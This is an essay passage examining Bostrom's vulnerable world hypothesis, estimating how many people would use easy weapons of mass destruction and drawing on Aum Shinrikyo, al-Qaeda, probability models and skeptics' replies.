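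A ruler can belong to the residual, because Bostrom's definition covers states as well as individuals. The forum post *The map of agents which may create x-risks* argues that any list of possible destroyers should include superpowers. But a ruler who launches a first strike because he fears one is responding to an incentive that would tempt many ordinary people in his position. So is a ruler who kills much of his own population to stay in power, which Bostrom classes as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. A ruler clearly belongs to the residual only if he would destroy cities without any such incentive, out of delusion or spite. Even then, his existence would not create a Type-1 vulnerability unless the technology were also easy to use.

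Some people may help build a bomb only as part of a group, because a leader tells them to or because everyone around them treats it as normal. A survey of individuals would miss such a person, since he would sincerely say no if asked in private a year before joining. It seems best to count him in the residual in one social setting but not in another. Groups can also prevent attacks, since each additional member might lose his nerve and call the police. Easy nukes removes that safeguard because a bomber needs no help.

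In several of these cases, whether someone belongs to the apocalyptic residual depends as much on his situation as on his character. Some members may be the monsters that the phrase suggests, but others would be people whom nobody, including themselves, would have considered dangerous a month earlier.

### Well-meaning people who make mistakes

People sometimes confuse the apocalyptic residual with the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom also helped to name. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all want to promote the common good. Each can take some action alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, it will still be taken if just one agent is optimistic enough to judge it beneficial.

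The formula for a leaked secret, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies here too, with *p* as each agent's chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. In one of the paper's examples, the agents' errors in estimating the action's value follow a bell curve, and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, so each agent has about a 16 percent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and about 97 percent with twenty.

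In their imaginary case, twenty technologically advanced nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead. In a real case, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The people in these cases share a goal but disagree in their judgments. Members of the residual may judge the consequences accurately and either want them or not care.

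Bostrom and colleagues recommend that well-meaning agents share their information, hold a vote, or set themselves a higher standard before acting alone. In one version of their model, a lone agent could act on any apparent benefit above zero, but an agent who is one of four should act only if the benefit looks greater than one standard deviation. These remedies depend on the agent wanting to avoid harm, so they can't be expected to stop someone who intends it.

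Unilateral action also has a defense that does not apply to the residual, whose members would blow up cities. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from mavericks who defied their contemporaries, and that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. The title of one reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes a stronger claim.

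The easy-nukes story involves both the unilateralist's curse and the apocalyptic residual. A physicist who sincerely believes in openness publishes the recipe, which is an example of the curse, and then a member of the residual reads it. A convinced negative utilitarian falls somewhere between the two. He wants to do good, as the curse assumes, but he disagrees with everyone else about what is good, so sharing the facts with him would not help. He might still agree to respect a vote, but if he would not, he belongs to the residual.

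### Ordinary people with bad incentives

Ordinary motives drive the Type-2 vulnerabilities, so their danger depends on how many people the incentives can sway. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive chose to. Similarly, it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. It becomes alarming when fear of the other side gives a normal leader a reason to strike. A Type-1 vulnerability, by contrast, depends on people with "quite unusual values".

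A useful test of whether someone belongs to the residual is to ask what an ordinary person would do in the same position. An ordinary person would probably drive a car, and might order a first strike in a bad enough crisis, but would not blow up a city out of nihilism.

Extortion doesn't fit this contrast well, because Bostrom's main example of a near-universal motive is economic gain. As long as nuclear extortion is risky and seldom pays, only very unusual people will attempt it. If it paid reliably, many more would be tempted, and the number of bombers would depend less on rare personalities and more on the size of the ransom. That world would be more dangerous than the one Bostrom describes, but part of the danger would be easier to reduce, because governments could make extortion less attractive by refusing to pay. Refusing would have no effect on people who never wanted money.

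## Why one person in a million could be enough

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if punishment were certain. He offers no data for this figure. The world has 8.2 billion people, according to the United Nations report *World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, so one in a million is 8,200 people. Whether 8,200 people could devastate civilization depends mainly on how often they would succeed and how many people each success would kill.

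### The argument in steps

Bostrom makes the argument for easy nukes in a few sentences of prose. As a list, it looks like this:

1. Almost any adult could make a weapon that destroys a city, working alone or in a small group.
2. Any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to use such a weapon, even at great cost to himself.
3. The world has billions of people, so at least hundreds of them would try.
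4. In the semi-anarchic default condition, the police would fail to stop many of the attackers, and no affordable defense would protect the cities.
5. The destruction of several hundred cities would devastate civilization.

The conclusion is that easy nukes would make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world left the semi-anarchic default condition.

The first premise is true by stipulation in the imaginary world. The third is an inference from the first two by the law of large numbers. By that law, if many independent trials each have the same chance of success, the share that succeed will be close to that chance. So if each of 8.2 billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, the number of willing people would almost certainly be within 300 of 8,200.

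### Trading ease against destructiveness

Bostrom compares three imaginary technologies to show that a weapon that is harder to make can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it does more damage.

- In "very easy nukes", anybody can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This would definitely be a Type-1 vulnerability.
- In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a whole year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. This might not qualify. The great majority of cities could escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous.
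- In "moderately easy bio-doom", the work again takes five semi-skilled people a year, but the product is a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. This would qualify, and he thinks that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Suppose *n* people or teams attack, a share *s* of them succeed, and each success kills *d* people. The attacks reach the death-toll threshold for devastation if *n* × *s* × *d* is at least 15 percent of the world's population. A weapon that kills ten times as many people per success can therefore cause the same total harm with only a tenth as many successful attacks.

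The bombers need not coordinate, so the formula adds up the destruction they cause separately. Bostrom explains in a note that this "allows the apocalyptic residual to come into play". One person acting alone would find it very hard to build hundreds of hydrogen bombs and take them to hundreds of cities without getting caught.

People this rare would have serious trouble forming a team. If one person in a million were willing and these people were scattered at random, someone who knows 1,000 people would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of knowing another willing person. But organizations such as al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bring them together, and Bostrom cites both groups' efforts to get nuclear and biological weapons as a reason to take bio-doom seriously. The danger from a weapon that needs a team therefore depends heavily on how many such organizations there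 are, whereas very easy nukes would be dangerous even if there were none.

### How many attacks would have to succeed

Fifteen percent of 8.2 billion people is 1.23 billion. The table shows how many successful attacks it would take to kill that many, and the success rate at which 8,200 attackers would be expected to do so.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Success rate needed |
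|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | over 100% |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 15% |
| 10 million | 123 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 13 | 0.16% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.02% |

The first row is roughly the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. With bombs of that size, 8,200 attackers could not reach the death toll unless many of them set off more than one. So one person in a million is enough only if the weapons are much bigger. Bostrom writes at one point of a "metropolis-busting H-bomb".

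The success rates in the upper rows do not depend on the size of the world's population. A world with twice as many people would have twice as many attackers, but twice as many people would also have to die to reach 15 percent.

When the attackers need many successes, a small change in their success rate can greatly change the chance of devastation. Suppose each successful attack kills a million people and attackers succeed or fail independently. If 16 percent of the 8,200 attackers succeed on average, the chance of reaching the 1,230 successes needed is over 99 percent. If the average is 14 percent, the chance is under 1 percent. Moderately better policing could therefore prevent devastation where the success rate is 16 percent but achieve almost nothing where it is 50 percent.

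### Whether there are enough large cities

The table ignores where people live. The full UN DESA report (2025) defines a city as a continuous area with at least 50,000 inhabitants and at least 1,500 per square kilometer. This definition suits the question because a bomb's death toll depends on population density, not municipal boundaries. In 2025 the world had 33 cities of 10 million people or more, with 7.6 percent of the world's population. Another 49 cities had between 5 and 10 million inhabitants (4.0 percent), and 429 had between 1 and 5 million (10.7 percent). Together, these 511 cities had about 1.83 billion inhabitants.

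If each attack killed a million people, the attackers would need 1,230 successes, but only 511 cities are that large, so they would have to hit the biggest ones repeatedly. Jakarta, with almost 42 million people, could in principle suffer about forty such attacks. Two thirds of the people in these 511 cities would have to die. This is possible, but only if few of the bombs hit small towns or areas already destroyed.

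The number of large cities puts a tighter limit on attacks that kill ten million people each. Only 33 cities have that many inhabitants, and killing everyone in all of them would reach about half the threshold of 15 percent of humanity. Such attacks could reach it only if the effects of each spread well beyond a single city, as fallout or an infection might.

Alternatively, each bomb might kill everybody in the city it hits. About 220 successes would then be enough if each attacker hit a different one of the largest cities, but the attackers are strangers and would not coordinate. At the other extreme, each might attack the place where he lives. A city of 20 million would then have about twenty attackers, and a city of one million would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one. A rough calculation using the average city size in each UN size class suggests that about one attacker in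 five, or some 1,640 in total, would have to succeed, because many would attack villages or cities that had already been destroyed.

These calculations use only the death toll, but a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade would also count as devastation. Bostrom does not estimate how many cities would have to be destroyed to cause that. It would presumably take far fewer than killing 1.23 billion people would, since large cities produce a disproportionate share of the world's output and frightened people would abandon many of the surviving cities.

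### When one success is enough

With bio-doom, a single success kills billions, so the important number is the chance of at least one. If many people each have a tiny, independent chance of succeeding, and λ is the expected number of successes, that chance is 1 − e^(−λ). It is 95 percent if λ is 3, 78 percent if λ is 1.5, and about 9.5 percent if λ is 0.1.

For 8,200 independent attackers, λ reaches 3 if about one in 2,700 succeeds. Thirty attackers, or about one person in 270 million worldwide, would be just as dangerous if each had a 10 percent chance of success. So for a weapon that kills billions at once, one person in a million could be far more than enough.

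### Adding a time scale

The formula does not show how long civilization would last. The physician John Sotos had addressed that question a year before Bostrom's paper circulated, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017; journal version January 2019). Sotos was studying how long technological civilizations survive, on Earth or elsewhere. This lifespan is one of the terms in Drake's equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy could be sending signals. His paper starts from the worry that biotechnology may give thousands or millions of individuals the power to end civilization, a power that very few people have had so far.

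In the model, *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that each of them will do so in a given year. The probability that civilization survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). When *P* is small, this is approximately e^(−*EPy*), so *EPy* corresponds to λ, the expected number of attacks over the period.

If 10,000 people are able to destroy civilization and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the risk over ten years is about 1 percent. If a million people are able and each has a yearly chance of one in a billion, civilization has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. The yearly risk is the same in both cases, because the number of able people (*E*) times each person's yearly chance (*P*) is one in a thousand. If a million people each had the higher chance of one in ten million, the median survival time would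 drop to about seven years. In this model, giving the capability to a hundred times as many people has the same effect as making each person a hundred times more likely to use it.

Sotos makes several strong assumptions:

- The people able to end civilization act independently of one another.
- They all have the same yearly chance of attacking, and this chance never changes.
- The number of able people also stays constant.
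- The weapon never fails, and its first use ends civilization.

The assumption that the weapon never fails is fairly mild, because *P* can stand for the chance of a successful attack. Giving everyone the same *P* also makes little difference, since a mix of more and less dangerous people with the same average would give almost the same result, as long as each person's yearly chance remained small. Holding *E* constant is more questionable, and it is optimistic if the technology keeps getting easier to use. Sotos based his values for *E* on the number of authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. This may overstate the danger, because many people who publish papers using the relevant techniques could not produce a civilization-ending pathogen.

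If *P* is constant and known, a thousand peaceful years would not lower the risk in the next one. But nobody knows *P*, so people who had lived through a thousand peaceful years with such a weapon would have good reason to think *P* was lower than they had feared.

Bostrom's one in a million is not a yearly rate, so it cannot simply replace *P*. If it were a yearly rate, and everyone on Earth had a weapon that ended civilization the first time it was used, the median survival time would be about 44 minutes. Neither author describes that world. In Sotos's model, a limited group has a weapon that ends civilization, while in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, almost everyone has a weapon that destroys one city.

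### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people willing to attack would help much. For some weapons, the number of willing people who can get one would have to fall to zero. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be about as likely to allow a million deaths as ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone alive. The residual needed for devastation could therefore range from one person to thousands. He suggests a log-uniform prior, which gives each order of magnitude (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) the same probability.

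Suppose the required number is spread in this way over *k* orders of magnitude, starting from a minimum *m*. If the actual residual is *R*, the chance that it is large enough is log₁₀(*R*/*m*) divided by *k*. Halving *R* lowers log₁₀ *R* by about 0.301, so the risk falls by 0.301/*k*. That is a drop of 10 percentage points over three orders of magnitude and 5 over six. The range from a million deaths to 8.2 billion covers about 3.9 orders of magnitude, which gives a drop of 7.7 points, near the middle of Bostrom's estimate.

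But these are percentage points of absolute risk, while Bostrom writes of a reduction of "5 per cent or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk", which sounds like a share of the existing risk. The two are about the same only if the risk starts close to 100 percent. He may have had that in mind, because a Type-1 vulnerability by definition makes devastation extremely likely. If the risk starts lower, the same cut is a larger share of it. With four orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 7.5 percentage points, which is 7.5 percent of a risk that starts at 100 percent, 15 percent of one that starts at 50 percent, and 75 percent of one that starts at 10 percent.

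The result also depends on where the actual residual falls in the range. If every attacker killed a million people, 1,230 would be enough, so a drop from 8,200 to 4,100 would make no difference. If a single success is enough, halving λ from 3 to 1.5 lowers the risk from 95 to 78 percent, a relative cut of about 18 percent, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the risk almost in half.

Halving the residual would also give civilization more time. In Sotos's model, halving *P* doubles the median survival time, for example from 700 years to 1,400. Bostrom's estimate leaves this out because it covers whether devastation happens, not when. Yet he argues elsewhere in the paper that even a short delay can be worthwhile, since a defense may arrive in the meantime. His estimate is therefore a weak reason to give up on reducing the number of willing people, especially if the risk is still low.

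### Where the inference could fail

We cannot use the law of large numbers to find the chance that a given person would destroy a city, and uncertainty about that chance does not average out over a large population. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one person in a million would destroy a city and that one in ten billion would. On average, he gives a randomly selected person about a one-in-two-million chance of doing so, which may seem appreciable, and he expects about 4,100 attackers. But he thinks the real number is either about 8,200 or very few, probably one or none. Even if 8,200 attackers would certainly devastate civilization, he should consider devastation about 50 percent likely, which is alarming but not "extremely likely".

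The simple form of the law also assumes that people decide independently, but the first attack could encourage or discourage others. If every two successful attacks inspired one more on average, 615 spontaneous successes would grow to 1,230. Later attacks might also fail more often, because the first ones had taught the police what to look for. The one-in-a-million figure already leaves out people who fear punishment, so they can't be subtracted again. Because attackers and police would react to the same events, the total would be much harder to predict than if attackers acted independently.

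The targets would change too, as people fled the cities. If half the inhabitants of the 511 largest cities left before most of the bombs went off, those cities would contain only about 11 percent of humanity, so killing everyone who remained would not reach the 15 percent threshold. A wave of attacks in the first week would therefore kill many more people than the same number of attacks over ten years. But moving almost a billion people out of the cities might cut world output enough to count as devastation. Fleeing would also be a poor defense against a contagious disease, which the refugees could carry with them.

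Finally, people change their minds, and a year gives them much more time to do so than an afternoon at the kitchen sink. If one person in ten gave up each month, only 28 percent would still be working after a year. If a team needed all five members to continue, and each decided independently, fewer than one team in five hundred would finish. Real teams might do better, because members can encourage one another and replace those who leave. Still, this supports Bostrom's judgment that moderately easy nukes might not be a Type-1 vulnerability. Dropouts are less reassuring for bio-doom, where one finished weapon may be enough. If a hundred such teams started and every team that finished succeeded, the chance of at least one success would be about 16 percent. If a thousand started, it would be about 83 percent.

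## Whether enough people are both willing and able

Bostrom offers little evidence for his figure of one person in a million. He comes closest when he remarks that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda "would likely have chosen to use" the nuclear and biological weapons they sought. If he is right, the apocalyptic residual has had at least some members. But two organizations are little evidence for the 8,200 people his figure implies worldwide, and neither ever had the means to destroy a city.

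### What evidence there could be

A survey cannot measure anything this rare. Suppose researchers asked a million people whether they would destroy a city, and one in a thousand said yes as a joke or by mistake. That would produce about a thousand false answers. If Bostrom is right, the million would include about one person who really would destroy a city, and that person might well lie.

Schmid (1997), in *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*, observed that, with few exceptions, non-state terrorists had killed fewer than a hundred people in a single event. One common explanation was that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Schmid thought there would be little to fear from them if the past predicted the future, but he did not rely on that because a single use of a weapon of mass destruction could kill tens or hundreds of thousands.

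More alarming predictions have not come true so far. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted after Aum's attacks in the 1990s that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, terrorists had not done so.

This record could mean that hardly anybody wants to kill on that scale, or that more people want to but cannot. Death tolls alone do not show which explanation is right. To find out, we would need to observe people who had an easy means of killing millions, and no private person has ever had one.

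Airline pilots come closest, since any of them could easily kill a few hundred people. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately flew his plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. Even in a profession that screens its members, someone occasionally uses this ability to kill. But a suicidal pilot who does not care about his passengers might still refuse to destroy a city.

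### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the best case to study because its leaders tried repeatedly to kill large numbers of people and some of them later talked about it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former Aum leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. Bleek, who worked on its early stages, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had previously questioned the key members in any detail about their biological weapons.

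Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Aum's leaders are therefore among the few known people who come close to the narrow definition of the residual, although they expected to survive the catastrophe.

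Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than any lone attacker. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, the group's money came from electronics businesses, restaurants and the estates that members signed over, and it recruited bright students and graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life. One senior member was a medical doctor, and the head of the biological program had done doctoral work in virology. The group also bought land in Australia, where it planned to look for uranium for a nuclear weapon.

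The biological program failed. In 1990 and again in 1993, members sprayed what they hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed no one. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. The chemical program produced the nerve gas sarin, which Aum released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack caused 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries, according to a newspaper column that Wittes (2011) quotes in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

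Wittes also reproduces the study's own summary of what went wrong:

- The leaders did most of the key work themselves. This helped to keep it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills.
- The hierarchy got the programs started and funded, then left them in the hands of people with poor judgment.
- The police were remarkably lax, yet even occasional enforcement, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted the work.

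As an example of the disruption, Bleek describes the 1990 arrest of three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police did not know they existed.

Aum also lacked practical skill. Its virologist had little experience with bacteria. Danzig said at the report's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek thinks that if the group had overcome any one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) stresses that it failed despite impressive resources, dedicated people and high motivation.

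How reassuring this is depends on whether the next group would be as inept. Bleek attributes Aum's troubles at least as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The study found that Aum persisted despite accidents and failures, and it treats a failed attempt as a warning that a successful one may follow.

The failure of the attacks hardly affects the size of the residual, though, because people who spray a city with something they hope is lethal have shown that they are willing, even if the substance turns out to be harmless. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out crimes that included assassinations and the release of biological and chemical agents. Ordinary members also helped, but probably often without knowing what the work was for.

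A dozen people was about one in ten million of Japan's population at the time, or one in 475 million of the world's, both well below one in a million. The Japanese figure is too high to generalize, since we look at Japan in those years only because of Aum. The world figure is a lower bound, since it counts only one group and leaves out everyone who never got the chance.

Aum also casts doubt on the idea that a fixed fraction of people would commit mass murder if they had the means. Its leaders became killers gradually. They concealed an accidental death in 1988, then killed a member who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. Each crime made the next one easier and made leaving more dangerous. The study found no evident resistance to the final step from conventional weapons to pathogens and chemicals, partly because the leaders had persuaded, isolated or killed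 anyone who dissented. If organizations create willing attackers in this way, the number of attackers depends on how many such organizations form and how long they last, and it could rise or fall sharply within a few years.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda had political enemies and no general wish to end civilization, so it fits only the broad definition of the residual. It never used a nuclear or biological weapon. On 11 September 2001 it killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, and all nineteen hijackers died. The attack showed that an organization could find people willing to kill thousands in an attack they were certain to die in. After it, there was no longer general confidence that terrorists mainly want attention.

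Al-Qaeda's deadliest attack used airliners that other people had built and that a few of its members could learn to fly. Aum Shinrikyo did its worst damage with chemical weapons, after its attempts at biological weapons had failed. Both groups did the most harm with weapons they could master, which suggests that they would have used an easier and deadlier weapon if one had existed.

### The case for taking such people seriously

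Torres argues that the people who might use a dangerous technology matter at least as much as the technology, and that scholars have neglected them. In a thought experiment, one world has many kinds of weapons that could destroy it, and almost every citizen can get them. Another has a single such weapon, which a quarter of the population can get. The first world would still be the better place to live if nobody there was eager to use the weapons and a few people in the second world were.

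An early version of Torres's typology, summarized in *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, has five kinds of agent: superintelligent machines, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. They might cause a catastrophe through "error" or "terror". Torres developed the subject in two 2018 papers, one titled "Who would destroy the world?". According to *who shapes global risk*, Torres tries in them to catalogue every kind of individual or group that could destroy the world, on purpose or by accident, and argues that concern about people who express omnicidal beliefs (a wish to kill everyone) should grow as dangerous technology becomes easier to get.

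Of the five kinds, only the idiosyncratic actors and the two kinds of terrorist are the private individuals or small groups that the easy-nukes argument depends on. The typology makes it hard to maintain that nobody would want to cause mass destruction, but it gives no estimate of how many people belong to each type, and there could be very few.

In an interview that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people "that could include someone" with omnicidal tendencies grows thousands or millions of times larger. A larger pool is more likely to include such a person, however rare the motive is. But if such people are rare enough, the chance remains small even when the pool is a million times larger.

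### The skeptics

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote his series because he thinks writers on existential risk overstate the dangers. On biology, he appeals partly to expert opinion and concludes that experts widely consider the existential risk this century to be quite low. One reader objected that his evidence, a few groups of researchers and a panel, was too limited to show what most experts believe.

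Even if Thorstad is right, his conclusion does not refute the easy-nukes argument. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far lower than an existential catastrophe. Thorstad is also writing about real biology, where the work is hard, whereas the easy-nukes argument supposes that mass destruction is easy.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is another skeptic about such catastrophes, in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). A skeptical argument that bears more directly on the size of the residual is that anyone who wants to kill strangers can already kill several of them with a car or a gun, and very few people do. If one American in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever the consequences, there would be about 340 such people in the United States, and it seems strange that most of them would not already have used a car or a gun to kill people.

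This is a good argument against a much larger residual, but a weaker one against one in a million. If those 340 people each committed one atrocity over forty years, the country would suffer eight or nine a year, which is not very different from how often Americans carry out mass shootings in public places. But many of those killers would not have destroyed a city, and some people who would use a nuclear bomb may see no point in shooting a few strangers.

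### Whether motive and competence go together

Skeptics also argue that even if some people do want mass death, few of them could cause it, which would explain why the world has been fairly safe.

Few people may be both willing and able simply by chance, since two rare and unrelated traits seldom occur in the same person. This protection is fragile because it depends on the skills staying rare. If one person in a million were willing and the share of people with the skills rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the expected number of people worldwide with both traits would rise from about 0.08 to about eight.

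The stronger claim is that skilled people are less likely than others to have destructive motives. Years of training filter out some violent or disturbed people and tend to give the rest a career, colleagues and a reputation to lose. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as others to be willing, the eight in the example would fall to fewer than one.

History partly supports this. Besides Aum's program, Bleek knows of only one non-state effort to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters mailed to American media offices and Congress in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, an expert did turn to murder, but some of the letters advised the recipient to take penicillin, which someone who wanted as many deaths as possible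 would be unlikely to write. Aum had vast ambitions but not enough skill.

Two cases cannot establish a general law that the will and the ability to cause mass destruction rarely occur together. Aum's recruits count against the strongest version of that law, because young graduates followed Asahara despite their education. A person can also acquire the skills first and the motive ten years later, and an organization can combine one member's hatred with another's training. It is reasonable to conclude that the combination has been rare so far, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.

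### What easy nukes takes away

Bostrom removes this protection by stipulating that a bomb takes little skill to make, so it no longer matters whether skilled people are peaceful. Aum's other handicaps disappear as well. A lone bomber needs no experts, so he does not have to choose between secrecy and expertise. He has no leader whose incompetent favorite could ruin the project, and no large facility to dismantle if an arrest nearby makes him nervous. Aum's failures are good evidence of how hard biological weapons were in the 1990s, but they are almost no guide to how the sect would have fared if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery.

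For the same reason, a count of past attackers could overstate or understate the residual. It would understate it if many people have wanted to cause mass destruction but never tried because the attempt looked hopeless. The count also leaves out anyone who would act only on impulse or out of curiosity.

Counting everyone who has committed mass murder would overstate the residual. Many attackers chose a limited target and would have been horrified to destroy the city around it. Others acted only because a group had gradually led them to it, and would never have built a bomb alone.

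This evidence is consistent with a rate of one in a million, but also with one in a hundred million, which would be about 82 people. If each of them killed a million people with a bomb, the total would fall far short of the death toll for devastation, though so few might be more than enough if they had a pathogen that could kill billions.

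## Whether such a technology is likely to exist

However many people would be willing to ruin a civilization, they can do it only if somebody discovers a technology that gives ordinary people the power of mass destruction. Easy nukes are impossible, so the argument applies to the real world only if some other technology of this kind can be discovered. Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field that could produce one, but he does not claim to know that any exists.

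### Luck so far

Bostrom thinks that luck rather than care explains why nobody has yet invented a technology that destroys civilization by default. He also thinks that nobody has grounds for confidence about the technologies not yet invented.

Calling the safe record lucky assumes that the urn contains black balls, which is part of what is in dispute. If it contains none, people were never in danger. Bostrom can fairly say that caution does not explain the record, since scientists try to pull out every ball as quickly as possible and show it to everyone. The record is therefore evidence about what the urn contains, but the strength of that evidence is still in question.

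Suppose that every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that every value of that chance between zero and one seemed equally likely before the first draw. After *n* safe draws, the probability that the next *m* draws will all be safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a thousand safe inventions, the next one is about 99.9 percent likely to be safe, but the chance that the next thousand will all be safe is only about 50 percent. Someone who instead began by giving even odds that the urn has no black balls should, after the same thousand safe draws, be about 99.95 percent confident that the next thousand will all be safe. Both estimates are consistent with the same history, so most of the disagreement comes from what people believed beforehand. Both calculations also depend on future inventions resembling past ones, which is doubtful for a field as new as synthetic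 biology.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the paper in November 2018 in an Overcoming Bias post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He acknowledged that Bostrom does not claim the actual world is vulnerable. But the paper appeared when many people in the technology world were saying that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes were making it easier for small groups to do great damage. Hanson was skeptical, and had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

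He later added supporting remarks from two other people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, had just plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons score about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

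Kelly's claim is too strong. The Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people in minutes, which nobody could have done with a sword, although an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might have. Sandberg's comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that organizations that can pay for it have gained most of the new destructive power. But a high price does not stop people from using something that others have paid for. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post made this point about thieves, and the September 11 hijackers did not have to buy the airliners.

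The missing trend is more reassuring if a black ball would arrive gradually, because the figures should then show mass destruction getting easier before it is too late. A sudden discovery might give no such warning. In 1938, no one could have predicted from a chart of past explosives that within seven years a single bomb would be more than a thousand times as powerful as any conventional one.

Hanson also objects to how people reason about such scenarios. He worries that planning around extreme but very unlikely outcomes could go badly, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme scenarios call for more governance and others for less, and they are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits should also look for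 unfamiliar drawbacks. He adds that existing institutions may handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and recommends studying how policymakers responded to alarming predictions about nanotechnology. His own priority is to improve how governance works, so that people get its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

All of this advice concerns how to respond to the danger, so someone could accept it and still think that a black ball is likely. Only the point about trends is relevant to whether the danger exists.

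### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) discusses "recipes for ruin". These are simple, easily executed instructions that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage, and that governments could hardly control. He treats whether they exist as the main disagreement about the future of technology.

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He implicitly believed this for most of his life. He thinks it was a sensible assumption when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but that the last hundred years of science should make people doubt it. He has found that many people would rather not discuss the question, and so keep the assumption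 without defending it.

Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses, which as worded could both be true. If easy nukes killed two billion people and civilization recovered, that devastation would make Bostrom's hypothesis correct, but the Friendly World Hypothesis could still be true because civilization would not have ended.

Nielsen uses Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, to show how badly intuition can fail. Leahy said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but the bomb seemed absurd to him because its plausibility depended on very new physics. Experts have also feared disasters that turned out to be impossible. In 1942, as Bostrom recounts, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the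 atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them.

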